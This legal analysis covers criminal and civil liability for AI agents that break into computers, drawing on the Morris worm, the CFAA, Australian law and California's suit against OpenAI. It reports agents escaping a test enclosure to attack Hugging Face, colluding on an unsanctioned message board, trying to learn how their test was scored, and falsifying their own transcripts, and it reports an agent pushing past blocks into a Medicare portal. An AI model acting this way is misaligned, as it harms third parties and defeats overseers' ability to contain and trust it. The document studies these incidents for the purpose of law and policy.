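The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996), said accidental damage should remain a crime because "it is the intentional act of trespass that makes the conduct criminal". Otherwise, the committee argued, hackers could break in knowing that any damage they caused would be a crime only if it was intentional or reckless. One can object that this punishes bad luck, since two people may break in the same way and only one may hit a fragile server. But both chose to break in, and the lower maximum penalty for accidental damage partly answers the objection.

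Morris would probably have faced a charge of reckless damage under the 1996 rules. He knew that extra copies could crash a computer, because he had designed a check to prevent them. He then weakened the check to make the worm harder to stop. If a jury had accepted that his miscalculation was merely careless, the maximum sentence would have been one year instead of five.

Under the 1996 rules, people with permission to use a computer were guilty only if they intended the damage. So if a company gives an agent full access to its own customer database and the agent wipes it, nobody has committed any of the three offences unless someone intended the damage.

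### A person who sets an agent loose

The man in the fourth break-in tells an agent without safeguards to make money by any means, and it attacks the records company and other targets he never chose. This is misuse if he meant it to commit crimes, and also loss of control if he can no longer stop it. Morris was in a similar position on the night of 2 November, although each copy of his worm stopped running when its host computer shut down.

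If the man had told the agent to break into any company it could and sell what it found, *Morris* would be a close precedent. The man would have intended unauthorised access to other people's computers, and the agent would have carried it out. He would not have chosen the records company himself, but Morris did not pick his victims one by one either. To convict the man of taking information, the prosecutor would not need to show that the agent copied the patient files, because the Senate Judiciary Committee intended "obtaining information" to include merely reading it.

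Suppose the agent also crashes the company's servers, which the man never wanted. His deliberate act of sending the agent to break in would still be enough to support a conviction. He could hardly argue that the crash was too remote a result of what he did, because software that forces its way into servers may well crash some of them. If he was aware of that risk, the charge could rise from accidental to reckless damage. Under the 1996 text, a prosecutor could also add up several victims' losses over a year to reach the $5,000 threshold, so $500 of damage at each of twelve companies would have been enough.

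This is a sensible way to treat someone who releases a program he cannot control. If not knowing what it would attack were a defense, the most reckless releases would carry the least legal risk.

But the man in the fourth break-in gave a vaguer instruction, to make money "by any means". An agent could do that by trading shares or writing advertisements, so the prosecutor would have to prove that he intended it to break into computers. GAO explained in 1989 that people act "intentionally" if they aim for the outcome, and "knowingly" if they are aware that it is practically certain. On that reading, it would not be enough to prove that he thought break-ins were likely and did not care. Congress extended the damage offences to cover recklessness and accident, but it did not extend the access offences in the same way. Someone who is reckless about whether his agent will break into computers is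 therefore hard to convict under the CFAA, even if the damage is enormous.

The details of what he did would then matter a great deal. A jury could easily infer that he wanted the model to break in if he removed its refusals to hack and gave it a list of stolen passwords, but the inference would be weak if he only removed its refusal to write pornography. His later conduct could also be evidence, since someone who learns of the first break-in and keeps paying for the agent's computers will struggle to deny that he intended the second. Morris, by contrast, tried to stop his worm, though that was no defence to the break-ins it had already carried out.

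The prosecutor must also find the person who deployed the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reads President Trump's June order on AI and computer crime as aimed at that person, and points out that agents may create further agents. It proposes registering every agent when it is created, so that investigators could trace the chain back to a person. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model is unlikely to register the agents he runs on it. Organisations could refuse to admit unregistered agents to their systems, but that would do little against an agent that breaks in.

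### Where the precedent stops

Morris intended to enter other people's computers but misjudged how fast his program would spread. A developer whose model escapes a sealed test mistakenly expected it not to reach anyone else's computers at all. In the test escape, the staff want the model to attack the developer's own machines inside the enclosure. Their permission to attack those machines does not extend to the records company's, just as the Labor Department employee had no permission to enter the FBI's computer. But the government must also prove intent, and Congress chose the word "intentionally" to exclude careless access. Even if the staff built the enclosure badly, *Morris* would not make them guilty unless they intended the model to get out and enter another computer.

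The same limit protects ordinary users. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which a cluster of cheap AI agents works on a person's home-network task. The AI agents survey nearby access points and consult an outside mapping service, and an agent identifying itself as a version of Claude authorises one of the routes. Along the way, they access government systems without authorisation, and two FBI agents visit the householder and call this a felony. Under *Morris*, he would not be guilty of that felony unless he intended the access. The paper raises the possibility that the AI developers might be responsible instead, but a developer that knew nothing of the task would have the same defence.

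Agents also make intent harder to prove. Morris wrote the worm's four methods of entry himself, so its code was good evidence that he wanted it to break in. Agents choose their own methods, and one told to obtain some data might buy it one time and steal it the next. *Operational Agency* argues that an AI system's own decisions leave the person too far removed from the act to have the required mental state. This goes too far where someone orders break-ins and leaves the details to the agent, since Morris did not know which computers his worm would enter either. The argument is much stronger where the person set a lawful goal and the agent decided to break in.

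Even someone who orders a break-in does not necessarily intend every crime the agent commits along the way. If the agent fails to get into the records company and blackmails a nurse for her password, the person who ordered the break-in intended the unauthorised access, but to convict him of the blackmail, a prosecutor would have to prove that he intended that too.

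## The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins and the criminal law

In June and July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Robert Morris wanted his worm to break into other people's computers, but nothing made public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted these break-ins. To convict OpenAI of taking information under the CFAA, a prosecutor would have to show that the company itself accessed the computers and did so intentionally. A prosecutor could argue that the company accessed them, but intent is much harder to prove, and most proposals for changing the law try to avoid the need to prove it.

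### Two break-ins nobody ordered

Early in July, OpenAI began testing how well several of its models could hack. According to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), an alert for companies on their legal exposure, OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards for the test and cut the test environment off from the internet except for one link through another company's software. On 9 July the models found a flaw in that software and got out. Two days later they entered Hugging Face's live systems, where they carried out about 17,000 actions. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that Hugging Face alerted the FBI. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders some days later.

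METR, a non-profit that studies AI companies' models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Some agents also falsified the transcripts of their own work, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI says it did not intend to release. OpenAI has since retired it, according to Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, also took part.

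The Australian break-in came first, on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and reached three other government systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Live Science, said the agent had met blocks and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The statistics portal contains aggregate figures on Medicare and medicines, while separate systems hold individual claims and payment details. The government complained that OpenAI took almost three months to tell it about the break-in, and a parliamentary inquiry followed.

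Other developers have made similar disclosures. Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, two of which had not noticed. Meta and Google have each reported an incident, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The Hugging Face attack closely matches the test escape, one of the four break-ins. The Medicare case looks more like the break-in that no one asked for, because the agent had a lawful research task. But *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists it among incidents during training or evaluation. If that is correct, OpenAI probably set the task itself, and there was no outside user to blame.

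### Who entered the computers

Most elements of the offence would be easy to prove. Hugging Face's servers are protected computers, and the Medicare portal probably is too, since the term covers foreign machines that affect American commerce. Neither owner had given permission, and at Hugging Face the agents used stolen credentials. Reading data counts as obtaining it. The prosecutor would still have to show that OpenAI, rather than its software, accessed the computers.

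An appeals court considered a related problem that summer. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can look for goods on a user's behalf. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the Amazon store, and sued under the CFAA when the assistant shopped there anyway. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted the order on 4 August, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

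The opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (FindLaw) relies partly on the word "whoever". The CFAA punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person, which in law includes a company. They considered the assistant a tool, however advanced. The browser ran on the user's own machine and fetched Amazon's pages. The assistant sent screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions for navigating the site but never contacted Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

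They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading of the statute might have made its own customers accomplices to hacking for using a browser it objected to. The court had ruled differently in 2016, when it held a company called Power Ventures liable for sending messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges in the Perplexity case explained that the court had assumed access in the earlier case without discussing it.

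Masnick (2026) concludes in *Ninth Circuit* that a person must have done the accessing and that the hard part is identifying that person. In the Hugging Face case there are few candidates, because no customer had given the agents a task and OpenAI was running them in its own test. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns developers that the result may differ where an agent contacts someone else's servers without a user in between. If a tool cannot access a computer in the legal sense, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the person who used the tool.

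The Ninth Circuit left open whether a company might control its assistant "in such a way as to gain entry" to someone else's servers. If access depends on control, OpenAI could reply that it accessed nothing, because it had lost control of the agents. A court should be slow to accept this argument, since it would give the best defence to the developer whose agents escaped most completely. Morris could not control his worm after releasing it, and the Second Circuit still treated the worm's break-ins as his. Morris released the worm on purpose, while OpenAI tried to keep its models in, and that difference bears on intent.

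An outside user would make it harder to say who accessed the servers. Suppose the user who wants hospital waiting times runs his agent in a browser on his own laptop. By the reasoning in the Perplexity case, he accesses the records company's servers when the agent breaks in, even though he doesn't know it is happening. If the same agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer seems more like the one who accessed them. It would be odd for criminal liability to depend on which computer sent the request when the user typed the same words both times. In practice, the intent requirement would usually protect both the user and the developer.

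### Whose intent counts

OpenAI's staff intended the models to attack targets inside the enclosure, and the company was entitled to permit those attacks. But Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the developers had intended the real break-ins. He also expected it to be hard to attribute an agent's own apparent intention to the company.

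American companies are usually easy to convict once an employee has committed a crime. Under federal law, a company is generally guilty if the employee acted within the scope of his job and at least partly to benefit the company. It can be guilty even if it told the employee not to break the law. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction over an illegal boycott, although managers had told its purchasing agent to stay out of it.

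The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who wrote that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. If a security tester at OpenAI got stuck on a puzzle and broke into Hugging Face to find out how it was scored, he would have a guilty mind. A court could attribute that state of mind to OpenAI even if his manager had forbidden him to leave the test network. The agents did the same thing for much the same reason, but there is no human state of mind to attribute. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* predicts that prosecutors will struggle with such cases and perhaps turn to civil statutes instead.

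A court could remove the difference by treating an agent as equivalent to an employee. The argument for this is that companies increasingly give agents work that employees used to do, and should not gain immunity from prosecution by replacing their staff. But an employer's guilt depends on the employee being capable of intending a crime. Matthew Tokson, who teaches law at the University of Utah, does not expect courts to find yet that anything nonhuman has that capacity. The Ninth Circuit's description of the assistant as a tool supports his view, since a tool has no intent that a court could attribute to its owner.

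Looking for a model's intent might not help prosecutors. Anthropic had told its models during the tests that they had no internet access. If they mistook real companies for part of the exercise, even a court willing to infer intent from their transcripts might find that they didn't intend to enter a stranger's computer. The Hugging Face agents found their own way out of the environment meant to contain them, so it would be harder to argue that they made the same mistake. But some of them falsified their transcripts, which makes the transcripts unreliable evidence of intent.

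Criminal law also has an older doctrine, innocent agency, for crimes committed through someone who is not guilty. If a man poisons a patient's medicine and an unsuspecting nurse administers it, the law treats the killing as his. The doctrine concerns human intermediaries, but it is easy to extend to software, and the federal statute on causing a crime leads to a similar result. It would cover the ordered break-in but not the test escape, because the person acting through the innocent agent must have the mental state the crime requires, and OpenAI's staff presumably did not intend to attack Hugging Face.

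The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that a company could face liability for the offence of reckless damage if it deliberately disabled safeguards while leaving a connection to the outside. But this offence, like the one in *Morris*, still requires the access to be intentional, so a company that was reckless about both the access and the damage has not committed it.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a prosecution would succeed. He told the news agency AFP that the company would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That is closer to what lawyers usually call knowledge, which is harder to prove than recklessness. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, is more open to a case. He believes the Justice Department has statutes it could use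 against a company that was reckless in testing its agents, and that after substantial damage it would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Under the CFAA, the department would still need to argue that the access was intentional.

OpenAI's knowledge would matter under either view. In May, its agents had flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Medicare break-in followed in June. If the staff running the July test knew about either incident, it would be harder for them to call an escape unimaginable, and a prosecutor would want to know exactly when the company found out. Later defendants will be less able to claim surprise. Britain's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs with OpenAI and Anthropic agents. Calo thinks foreseeability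 "shouldn't be so hard" to prove now that such things have begun to happen.

A foreseeable break-in is still far from an intended one. Even a developer who was sure that a model would escape arguably knew the break-in would happen without aiming at it, though a jury could infer a good deal about the intent of a company that kept repeating the same test with the same faulty enclosure.

The FBI has shown little interest in testing these limits. Its director, Kash Patel, wants to concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes, a narrower group than the CFAA covers, since it bans any intentional break-in. Attorney General Todd Blanche described a broader scope, saying that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law. When the Associated Press published its report, the FBI had announced no investigation into the AI agents' attacks.

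### Corporate culture in Australian law

Australia's federal Criminal Code gives prosecutors another way to prove that a company was at fault. Section 478.1 makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, meaning data behind some form of access control. The offender must intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. A company can also commit the offence, for which the penalty is a fine. The Code covers conduct abroad that has its result in Australia, so OpenAI's location would not by itself prevent a prosecution.

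Who accessed the computer matters less for the Australian offence, because a person causes unauthorised access under section 476.2 if their conduct substantially contributes to it. OpenAI probably contributed substantially by developing the agent and giving it the means to reach the portal.

A prosecutor would also have to attribute both conduct and fault to the company. Section 12.2 treats the physical acts of an employee, legal agent or officer as the company's if that person was acting within the scope of their job or authority. An AI agent is none of these, so the prosecutor would have to rely on what OpenAI's people did when they set up the task and gave the agent its tools.

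Section 12.3 then attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager, or by showing that the company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture requiring people to obey the law. Corporate culture includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices, either in the whole company or in the part where the events happened.

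Suppose OpenAI's engineers had repeatedly seen research agents get past login pages, and their managers had praised the results and shipped the model. Even if no engineer intended the agent to enter the Medicare portal, a prosecutor could argue that the company tolerated unauthorised access as a way of completing tasks, and would look for proof in test reports, internal messages and the rewards used in training. The argument would fail if the company had instead blocked such models, investigated each incident and made a mistake in one setting. Late notice to the Australian government might be evidence of the company's attitude, but only if OpenAI had known about the break-in for some time.

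The main objection to using section 12.3 here is that it assumes there is an offence for the company to have permitted. Legislators were thinking of human wrongdoers, such as truck drivers who break speed limits because the firm's timetable leaves them no choice. OpenAI would argue that nobody at the company committed the offence, and that tolerating software that oversteps its limits is too vague to count as intending a particular intrusion. Australian courts have seldom had to apply the culture provisions, so the outcome is uncertain. Even so, section 12.3 lets a court consider how the company was run, which is where the fault in such a case is likely to be, whereas the American rule generally requires a guilty employee.

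### If nobody had a guilty mind

If no employee intended the break-ins and the agents cannot intend anything in law, there may have been harm that looks exactly like a crime but nobody who committed one. This is the responsibility gap that Matthias described. For a hacking test, there is a convincing argument that people made all the decisions that mattered. OpenAI's staff chose to test for hacking, reduced the safeguards and left a link to the outside, and one expert accordingly called the Hugging Face attack "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI". On this view, the defendants are easy to find, but the law has no crime that fits their carelessness. The argument is less convincing for a user who gave an ordinary task to a well-tested agent and had no reason to expect trouble.

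Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would judge the people behind AI systems by objective standards, such as a presumption that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. If an escape was a foreseeable result of running a hacking test with a link left open, a court could treat OpenAI as having intended it. Companies could then not avoid liability by using software that has no intentions. The presumption suits claims for damages, but in a criminal trial it conflicts with *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). The US Supreme Court held in that case that jurors must not be told that the law presumes such an intention, because the prosecution has to prove every element of the crime, including the state of mind. A court therefore cannot presume the intent that the CFAA requires, though Congress could create an offence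 that requires less than intent.

Another possibility is to punish the AI system itself. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) examined cases in which software causes harm that would be criminal if a person did it, and no person is to blame. They argued that punishing the software would be coherent in theory, because the law already punishes companies, which have no minds of their own, and sometimes convicts people without proof of fault. It might also deter developers and express public condemnation. But they rejected the idea because it would have significant drawbacks and require radical changes to the law. They preferred modest changes to the crimes that people can commit, perhaps with wider civil liability.

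The comparison with companies is also weak because a fine affects the people who own or manage a company, whereas an AI model has no money or anything else a court could take from it. The harshest sentence would presumably be deletion. OpenAI withdrew its internal model without a court order, and OpenAI bore the loss.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) starts from the observation that the legal system directs its commands at human beings. Animals, for example, can act but cannot break the law. The paper proposes designing AI agents to obey the law and imposing legal duties on them directly, without necessarily giving them rights. It mainly concerns future agents far more capable than those available when it was published. Under this proposal, a court could ask whether an agent had breached a duty, and whether its developer had taken the required steps to make it obey, without having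 to find a person who wanted the crime.

The most serious objection is that the proposal relies on the control that failed in these incidents. OpenAI wanted its models to stay inside an enclosure but could not keep them there, and obeying the law is harder, since even judges disagree about what counts as authorised access. In a hacking test, the developer has also deliberately weakened the model's refusals. Still, a developer could aim for a model that attacks whatever it has permission to attack and stops when it reaches a stranger's computer. If that became technically feasible, failing to build such a model would be good evidence of carelessness.

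### A test prosecution and a new offence

*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) examines hacking law's assumption that a human intended the break-in. According to the Institute for Law & AI's summary of the article, there is a plausible argument for applying the CFAA to the recent incidents, but courts would have to resolve difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. Prosecutors should test the argument, and Congress should amend the statute to expressly cover developers and deployers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents.

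A test prosecution would at least clarify the law. The judges in the Perplexity case noted that there was little or no case law on responsibility for AI agents, and companies have to guess what their duties are. If the government lost because nobody had intended the access, Congress would know what to change. But a criminal trial is a harsh way to settle an uncertain point, and the rule of lenity resolves ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. A conviction might also punish a company for disclosing what it found, and companies that expect to be prosecuted may choose not to look for intrusions. Anthropic's review found two that the victims had missed.

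Under a policy that Insurance Journal reported in 2022, federal prosecutors must consult the Justice Department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charges, including those based on a new legal theory. If the section objects, they must notify the deputy attorney general, who can stop the case.

The proposed recklessness offence would make a bigger difference. For the test escape, the government would have to prove that the developer knew of a substantial risk that the model would get into someone else's computer, and unreasonably ran the test anyway. Anyone who tests hacking models knows there is some risk, so the trial would be about whether the enclosure and the monitoring were good enough. The man who tells an agent without safeguards to make money "by any means" would also be easier to convict, because a prosecutor would no longer have to prove he wanted it to break in.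 An ordinary user looking for hospital waiting times would be safe from conviction unless he saw and ignored warning signs.

Fear of prison might still discourage useful testing. The word "unreasonably" partly reduces this risk, because a jury could consider why the test was necessary and what precautions were normal. But until the industry agrees on standards for enclosures, juries and developers will find it hard to tell which precautions are enough.

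Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed going further. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had introduced a bill on liability for hacking by AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would come under the CFAA if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards against it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

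In MeriTalk's wording, the agent acts recklessly. Recklessness is a state of mind, so this would bring back the problem of the missing mind. It would be better to require that the operator was reckless. Hawley's own account avoids the problem, because he wrote in the Washington Post that users should be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports.

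The provision on developers requires little fault for criminal punishment. Its phrase "reason to know" is the language of negligence, since a person can have reason to know something without knowing it. Murphy speaks of prison for the heads of large AI companies. Developers of frontier models test for hacking ability and can hardly claim ignorance, so most cases would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. In the test escape, the developer has removed some safeguards on purpose and would have to argue that a well-built enclosure was a reasonable substitute. A small company that adapts someone else's model might be convicted because it should have discovered an ability it never looked for.

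The bill's prospects are doubtful. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the Senate hearing he chaired on 30 September ended without agreement on what to do next. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. A defendant could cite this to show that nobody could have stopped the agent in time, and a prosecutor could cite it to show that the company knew when it started the run that it would be unable to supervise the agent.

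Proving a case would be difficult under either proposal because the developer holds most of the evidence. To show that a company was reckless, the government would need the warnings its engineers wrote before the test. This would give careless companies that record no concerns an advantage over cautious ones that record them all. A "reason to know" standard would remove some of that advantage, since a jury could consider what a competent developer would have found out, but people could then go to prison for a risk they never noticed.

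## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and civil liability for an agent's acts

A civil court can order a company to pay for harm or to change how it works without finding that anyone intended a crime. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which its agents acted without permission. It was the first suit by a state over these cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Victims who want compensation would mostly have to rely on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence, liability for defective products and strict liability. In all three, it matters whether a person told the agent to do harm.

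### The state's case

Bonta's office had already opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two statutes. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, part of the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment weeks before the attack. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. International Business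 Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

These claims avoid most of the problems a prosecutor would face under the CFAA. A business practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. Intent could matter again if the state argues that the break-ins were "unlawful" because they violated a hacking statute, since it would then have to prove the elements of that statute. The deception claim also depends on what OpenAI promised, so a developer that had never described its safeguards would not be liable under that claim, even if its agents were more dangerous.

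The nuisance claim doesn't depend on promises, but it is less certain to succeed. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes, knowing it was dangerous. That paint was still on the walls, but the attack on Hugging Face is over, so the state needs to show that OpenAI's testing remains a danger. It cites the company's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. Some of the cases may be trivial, and probably none meets Bengio and colleagues' much stricter definition of loss of control.

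Bonta plays down the idea of rogue AI. In his complaint, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes him stating the rule as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". Because this rule includes testing, it covers models that OpenAI never released.

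The state wants a court to order safer testing and development. It also asks for the return of money OpenAI gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. Counting misleading statements as violations could produce a far larger sum. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under California's consumer laws against Johnson & Johnson for deceptively marketing pelvic mesh. NPR reported that the state also wants damages, but the title of the complaint doesn't mention them. The penalties would not compensate Hugging Face.

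OpenAI has so far answered through the press. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told NPR that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also listed the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Pusateri's point about other companies may be a fair political one, though TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta was examining Anthropic too. The point is a weak legal defence, because if every major developer has had this problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected it.

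Campaign groups had sued five developers under the same Unfair Competition Law the week before. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and asserts that no reliable method exists to control their systems. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. The groups will probably argue that they had to spend money responding to the developers' conduct. The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of spending as a loss in a 2023 case about a health insurer.

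### The defence California abolished

If a victim sued for damages in California, OpenAI could not argue in its defence that its agents had acted on their own. Assembly Bill 316 removed that defence from 1 January 2026, before the break-ins. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The rule is now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the rule "narrow but targeted".

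AB 316 does not create a new claim, so the victim must still prove negligence or some other wrong. The Legislature also made clear that defendants may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. If an agent breaks in while collecting hospital waiting times, the developer may not argue that it isn't responsible because the agent made the choice, but it may argue that no competent developer would have expected an agent to do this. Both arguments rely on the same transcripts, so judges will have to explain to juries which use of them is allowed. The foreseeability argument gets weaker each time someone reports a similar incident, whereas the barred argument would have become stronger as agents grew more autonomous.

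Comparative fault matters more when a user has deliberately misused an agent. In California, each defendant who is at fault generally pays only his own share of damages for distress and other non-financial harm. After the break-in that the user ordered, a jury could assign most of the blame to him, and patients would have to collect that share from him even though he may have no money or may never be found. Jurors cannot assign a share to an agent, because it is not a legal person. After the model's escape from the test, the developer could still blame a company whose software had let the model out, or the records company for poor security.

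### Negligence

California generally holds people responsible for harm caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", according to the California Legislature's analysis of AB 316. If the records company sued the developer after the ordered break-in, it would first have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care. American courts are reluctant to make anyone protect strangers from another person's crimes, though less so when the defendant created the risk. The records company would then have to prove that the model's safeguards were inadequate. According to Lawfare, courts treat failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and sometimes treat breach of a protective statute as conclusive.

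The developer would argue that the user's free and deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. That defense fails if the crime is exactly what the defendant should have guarded against. A hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room cannot avoid liability by blaming the thief. Developers know that hackers want to use their models, so a developer that neglected its safeguards is in much the same position. The developer may have a stronger defense if the user could have done the same damage with a rival's model, because the hack might have happened anyway.

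Causation is easier to prove after the test escape, because no customer stood between the developer and the harm, and the break-in would not have happened without the test. The parties would mainly dispute whether the developer could foresee an escape and whether its enclosure was good enough. The developer could not defend itself by showing that nobody had predicted the particular flaw the model used. When the agent breaks in during an ordinary task, the victim would more likely sue the deployer or the developer than the user, who is a poor target for a claim unless he ignored a warning.

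Several pending suits will test how far developers are liable for their users' violence. Reuters counts more than 30 over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims. Another suit alleges that OpenAI knew a woman's stalker was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) on her behalf includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which usually applies to people who lend a car to a driver they know to be unfit. A developer that knew a particular user was dangerous could foresee his crime much more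 easily.

Earlier incidents can have a similar effect. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), the California Supreme Court held that a shopping centre had no duty to hire guards against a violent attack it had little reason to expect. The court said that without similar earlier crimes, plaintiffs could rarely, if ever, show that an attack was foreseeable enough to require such an expensive precaution. GTG-1002's campaign therefore makes it easier to demand safeguards against hackers who misuse a model, and the Hugging Face attack makes it easier to demand enclosures. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "unprecedented", but no developer can say that about the next such attack. OpenAI has since described the attack as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered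 the public* (2026).

An incident makes only similar ones more foreseeable. A developer can learn a good deal about the next hacking test from an escape during an earlier one, but less about an agent that books flights. The Medicare break-in is a better warning for that kind of agent. Companies may also hesitate to publish incidents that plaintiffs could later use against them. California's evidence rules reduce this problem by barring plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence. But the rules do not stop a plaintiff from using an old incident report to show what the company knew before the next break-in.

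Even a victim with a strong case may recover little. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost customers when a leak drove residents away, because the businesses had suffered no injury to people or property. The records company would mainly have to pay for investigators and notifying patients. A developer could argue that these are purely financial losses too, since copying files leaves the originals intact.

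### Defective products

If a product was defective, product liability lets a victim win without proving that the maker was careless. Under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Bystanders can sue as well as buyers, so the records company need not have been a customer to sue.

A model that breaks into servers when asked for hospital waiting times fairly clearly fails the consumer test. A break-in that the user ordered is harder to call a defect, because the model did what the user wanted, as a gun does when a robber fires it. The records company would have to argue that a safer model would have refused. Makers must allow for foreseeable misuse, but that may not include a user spending weeks defeating good safeguards.

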